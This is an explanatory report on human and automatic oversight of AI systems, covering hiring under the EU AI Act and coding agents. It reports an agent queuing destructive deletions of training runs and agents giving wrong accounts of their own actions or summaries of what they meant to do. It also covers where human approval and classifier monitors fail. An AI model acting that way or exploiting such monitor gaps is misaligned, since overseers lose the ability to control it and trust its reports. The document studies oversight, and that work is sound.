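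Unfair treatment may not show in any single application. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which the provider says that every group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the minimum. With numbers this small, a fair system would produce a gap of at least one person about four times in five. If it selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but a fair system would almost never produce a gap that large. The recruiter therefore needs totals from several months and help from someone who can analyse them. Even a system that meets the provider's 80 per cent minimum may break EU discrimination law, which depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

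The power to override is of little use if the recruiter needs a manager's permission to reinstate an applicant or loses a bonus for slowing down the process. If the system sends rejection emails immediately, stopping it comes too late for the applicants who received them. Holding the emails for two days would give the recruiter time to reverse mistakes. The company would also need enough trained staff to read applications by hand while the system is off.

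The company also gets little feedback, because it rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Mackworth's radar operators had the same problem with submarines they missed. The company can address this by secretly placing some strong applications among the rejected ones. If the recruiter finds 13 out of 20, the measured detection rate is 65 per cent. The company can repeat the test after the system changes.

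Few companies seem ready to do this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

### Green's objection

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies like this can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Governments use such policies to justify algorithms that would otherwise seem too risky, claiming that a person will catch the mistakes. But experiments show that people often follow bad advice and override good advice. The safeguard does not work as promised, yet it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets officials avoid asking whether they should use it. Green proposed that agencies first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that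 their form of oversight works, then submit both to public review.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize rules for AI for listing what overseers must be able to do but rarely considering whether people can do it. The hiring example supports this criticism, because the overseer needs time, statistics and authority, which the law mentions only in general terms.

But poor oversight can still help. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, people overlooked most of the faults that the automatic system missed, but the few they caught still raised the total number detected. The Act also has separate requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after those are applied. Green's objection is strongest where a person's presence exempts a system from the other rules. Laux and Ruschemeier identify such a gap in Article 6(3), which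 can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it only supports a human assessment. The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, and a person who relies too much on the system may in practice let it make the decision.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", even if they had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the system's reputation. Elish's main examples were Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447.

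Investigators of both accidents also criticised the design and training, so blame does not always fall only on the operator. A later case fits her argument better. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone, so there was some basis for the blame. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, the kind of job the 1951 Fitts report had advised against.

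The AI Act places its duties and fines on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. That gives overseers some protection, but an employer could still dismiss a recruiter who approved a bad rejection of a job applicant. The company's records should therefore show who approved the rejection and how much time and authority that person had.

### Accountability and appeals

Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert accept that human intervention does not solve every problem and will not work without proper governance. They still want to keep it to guard against organisations abdicating responsibility, and they recommend assessing a system's effects on people's data rights before it is introduced and throughout its use.

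This is a good reply to Green when someone challenges a decision. An applicant can explain that the system misread a foreign degree, which gives the recruiter new information about that case. The recruiter can then correct the mistake without having to outperform the system across 300 applications. Article 26 helps by requiring deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is used in decisions about them.

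EU data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and adding a nominal human reviewer does not exempt a decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

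Appeals also depend on people knowing that something went wrong. Most rejected applicants cannot see how the system read their application or compare it with anyone else's, so the company would still need to check a sample every day.

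## People supervising AI agents

The recruiter in the hiring example judges finished decisions, but a programmer supervising a coding agent has to judge a long chain of actions, some while the agent is still working. In the earlier example of the shop that charged some customers tax twice, the agent may first propose a plan, which the programmer accepts or sends back. It then edits files and runs commands, and may ask permission before each edit or command. The record of its actions and explanations can run to hundreds of entries. At the end, the programmer gets a list of changed lines, some test results and a summary, and decides whether the new code goes live.

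For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise AI agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Much of the supervision happened before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must never delete, drafted plans with the agent and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to check.

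The developers rarely watched the agent at work. When they did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it from an indirect sign, such as a task taking unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through did not fix the problem, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The developers did most of their checking at the end, and some read every line of code that other teams would depend on. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. This finding may not hold for agents that people now leave running for hours.

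### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a side effect called approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop looking closely at the requests. Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them many chances to do this.

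The first four figures below come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rest come from reports by The Decoder and Blockchain News on a study Anthropic published in February 2026.

| What users do | How often |
|---|---|
| Approve a request for a single action | 97% of requests |
| Reject a plan | 39% of plans |
| Start with permission requests switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
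| Have ever switched them off, or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands | 62% of users |
| Approve everything automatically, as a new user | About 20% of sessions |
| Approve everything automatically, after about 750 sessions | More than 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent, as a new user | About 5% of turns |
| Interrupt the agent, as an experienced user | About 9% of turns |

Experienced users apparently stop approving each step and interrupt more often instead. Part of the change may have little to do with trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

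An approval rate of 97 per cent does not prove that anyone was careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of commands. Moray and Inagaki made a similar point about pilots who seldom check a reliable autopilot. To find out whether reviewers are checking the commands, someone has to insert one that they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people supervising an AI agent would refuse a dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automatic classifier, a separate AI system that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People refused about 17 per cent of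 dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired.

Using both the classifier and the testers would have added very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so together they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

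The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. The comparison also counts dangerous commands caught but not safe ones wrongly blocked, which favours a stricter reviewer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default in August 2026. It found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

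More encouragingly, people rejected 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single actions, which suggests that they do think about a decision when it is large enough to be worth the effort. People presumably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, so the 39 per cent figure does not measure how many bad plans they caught.

### When the code looks right

A finished change can be too long to read properly, and the developers in the 2025 interviews had found ways to avoid reading it. Several judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, skimmed the summary, or trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer had released a feature in the programming language Go, which they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

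An experiment has since measured how well such checking works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed automatic checks in two others, with a comment explaining the problem, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

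Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant had to read the refund line in the code, or think of trying a charge followed by an equal refund and know that the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got:

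| Stage reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Worked on the task | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without following this path. Nearly everyone checked something, so laziness is a poor explanation. The biggest loss came from general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code without saying what to look for.

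Knowing how to program helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not.

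A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a hint at best. The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier code performed.

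Four of the six tasks started with faulty code, far more than a professional would expect. The defects varied greatly in difficulty, with people fixing 8 per cent of them on one task and 75 per cent on another. The experiment also had no group writing the code unaided, so it measured how often people missed the agent's mistakes, but not whether they would have made fewer of their own.

### Endsley's five ironies of AI

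Three years before these studies, Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extended Bainbridge's argument to systems that learn from data. She proposed five ironies:

| Irony | Reason or evidence she gave |
|---|---|
| AI is still not very intelligent | Chatbots invented facts, and learned systems coped badly with situations unlike their training |
| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | Nobody can read its rules directly, and they may change as it learns |
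| The more capable the AI, the worse people are at making up for its faults | In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency |
| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases | Even its developers may not know what the training data left out, and people start from its recommendation when they form their own view |
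| The more natural its language, the harder it is to judge its reliability | ChatGPT gave false accounts on 80% of a set of misinformation topics, in confident prose |

The first irony is outdated. In 2023 Endsley could describe generative AI as an excellent mimic that rephrased its data, but that description is hard to apply to systems that have since settled open problems in mathematics. The other four ironies do not depend on AI being weak, and three of them predict that the problems they describe will get worse as AI improves.

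Her evidence came mainly from cockpits, cars and early chatbots, because there was almost none about agents. There is now direct evidence for the third irony, from the participants who were sure of code they had failed to check. The second is less certain, because a programmer can ask an agent to explain its code or draw a diagram of it, as one of the interviewed developers did, and nobody could do that with an autopilot. This helps only if the explanation is right.

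Endsley recommended several remedies, including designing displays that show what the AI has perceived and what it will do next, giving people a meaningful share of the work, and having them practice the task without AI. She also wanted developers to test the person and the AI together before release. The experiments with planted commands and defects are tests of this kind, but researchers ran them after the products were released.

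### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2026, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces more than a person can follow, so the person approves its output with less thought. The person also gradually loses the skill needed to judge the work by doing less of it. Developers may then train or evaluate agents on those approvals, which rewards agents for plans and summaries that are easy to approve and makes them even harder for the next overseer to question.

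The evidence for these steps is uneven. Interviews and experiments with agents support the claim that people approve without enough thought. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about loss of skill on older work by Bainbridge, Endsley and others, and on research on other uses of AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call the training loop potential and infer it from how people reward chatbots that flatter them. Nobody has yet followed overseers for months and shown that supervising agents made them worse at it.

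Using AI and overseeing it are also different activities. A programmer who only clicks "approve" on an agent's code gets much less practice at reading code than one who reads every line. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, but the results varied with how they used it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. A company can decide before work starts which actions need approval, so that people see fewer requests. An overseer can write down a judgement before seeing the agent's, or review related changes in one batch. The company can plant known errors and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. It can also rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and assign approvals only to people who don't gain from approving quickly.

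Some of these have good support elsewhere, but few have been tested with agents. They also have drawbacks, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Recording how long each person takes to approve is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to wait before clicking. Users also tend to dislike systems that make them stop and think.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to keep up. The point about actions is fair, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly doubled their success rate within one session. Some adaptation is therefore possible when people find out what they missed, though programmers at work often don't find out.

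### The colonoscopy study

The best-known direct evidence of skill loss with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic.

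In the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found about 31 per cent lower odds of detection. The study had no clinics that went without AI throughout, so a change in referrals or workload at that time could explain part of the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

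Three months also seems a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. A change of habit is at least as plausible. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues mention another group's finding that doctors looked around the screen less when AI was marking it. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marker may keep waiting on days when the AI is off. If so, the loss might be quick to reverse, but that would not have helped the patients examined on those days.

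van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, preferred to call the change skill reallocation. Doctors who leave the spotting to AI may put more effort into examining the whole surface or deciding what to do about a growth. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need without AI, and recommended regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials. There is contrary evidence too. An editorial on another study, titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study's result "a reassuring signal".

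A hospital also has to consider how much AI helps while it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect this figure is too high, because doctors in the comparison groups may have grown used to AI and done worse without it.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reserves

An organisation may knowingly let its people lose skills, and Gan and Gan model this choice. They measure the ability to tell errors from good work by the square of d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, because values from separate sources of evidence can then be added. Staff without special training contribute 0.25, trained skill adds a further amount, and the automatic checker adds 2.25 if it is weak or 16 if it is strong. If people may wrongly reject 5 per cent of good work, the share of errors found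 is Φ(√total − 1.645), where total is the sum of these values and Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

The formula gives the benefit of raising trained skill from 2 units to 3:

| Automatic checker | Errors found with 2 units | Errors found with 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% |
| Weak | 68% | 76% |
| Strong | 99.6% | 99.7% |

An extra unit of skill costs the same in every row. It adds almost no benefit while the strong checker is running, so its main value is as insurance against the checker stopping. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation with the weak checker keeps 5.12 units of skill. One with the strong checker keeps 0.48, so it finds only 21.5 per cent of errors when its checker first stops. It then starts training again and finds 62.6 per cent after five periods and 71.5 per cent after ten.

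Nobody in this model is complacent, and the managers foresee the loss and bear the full cost of every error. On average they are right to buy the strong checker, because the organisation then misses 8.8 per cent of errors over the long run, compared with 15 per cent with the weak checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23 per cent. Requiring that staff always be able to find half of the errors unaided would raise costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the strong checker and would not raise them for the one with the weak checker.

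An organisation can't rely only on retraining people when the checker fails, because training takes time. If staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and benefit from new training only after four periods, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to stay at or above 1 until the training takes effect. The organisation can also accept more false alarms for a while. If staff are allowed to reject 20 per cent of good work instead of 5, the detection rate at the start of the interruption rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

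All of these numbers follow from assumed values. The model also treats people and the checker as independent sources of evidence, which Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt. Its testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5 per cent of those it let through, so both seem to have had trouble with the same commands. The model also starts timing only when everyone knows that the checker has stopped. A checker that keeps running but misses a new kind of error could allow damage for much longer. Gan and Gan propose regularly testing people and the checker on planted errors, separately and together. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, such a test would reveal a large loss of skill but could miss a small one.

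### How agents differ from cockpits and plants

The programmer with the tax problem can usually stop the agent and read the record later, whereas the crew of Flight 401 could not stop in mid-air. The older findings on slow takeovers therefore matter less here. Endsley and Kiris's participants needed longer to decide after their expert system failed, and Bainbridge's operators had no time to work out the state of the plant, but a few extra minutes rarely matter to someone fixing a website. The record also stays on the screen, unlike the double jump in Mackworth's test, so there is less reason to expect a steep vigilance decrement in people who review it afterwards.

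Pausing is useful only to someone who has noticed a problem. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could take their time and still missed most of the silent defects. Some actions are also irreversible. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent tried to stop programs across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before the deletions ran. So with agents, research on whether people notice a failure matters more than research on how fast they recover from one.

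Plants and cockpits also provide measurements that can be checked against a target. If an autopilot is set to 10,000 feet, an engineer can attach an alarm to any deviation from that altitude. Nobody can set an alarm for a wrong tax figure without first working out the right one. Several remedies that served nuclear plants well, including alarm limits and symptom-based emergency procedures, are therefore weaker for open-ended work, because they need a list of dangers drawn up in advance. Rasmussen's point about knowledge-based behaviour applies more strongly, because an overseer with no rule to follow has to imagine how the work might have gone wrong. The better results of advanced programmers suggest that this takes real knowledge of the subject. Figures from experiments with gauges and moving markers are a poor guide to how often programmers will miss a defect.

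An agent also writes its own account of what it did. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the reasons an agent gave for its actions were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that it stated them just as confidently as the correct ones. Three Mile Island had a simpler version of this problem, where a light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. An agent's summary may likewise describe what it set out to do rather than what it did. This strengthens the case for an independent reading, which for a programmer could be a test that someone other than the agent writes from the shop's tax rules. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking summaries against the raw record. The problem also weakens Wickens's remedy of making automation easier to follow, because an explanation that may be wrong can't be expected to help in the same way.

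The last large difference is that other AI systems now do much of the monitoring. The 1951 Fitts report recommended that machines monitor people because machines do not get bored, and Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. The vigilance decrement is therefore a weaker objection to oversight as a whole than it was when a person had to do all the monitoring.

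Automatic monitors also have blind spots. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a more urgent danger, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models reported the danger almost every time when asked for everything significant, but in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule. In a smaller test of 24 cases, a second AI check with open-ended instructions caught every omitted finding. The study used older models and medical cases, but a monitor that looks only for listed dangers in an agent's actions could plausibly have the same weakness.

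Good automatic monitoring makes the findings on complacency and lost skill more relevant, because it leaves people with less to do and less reason to watch. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge requests when the agent has already run into trouble, perhaps after hours without approving anything.
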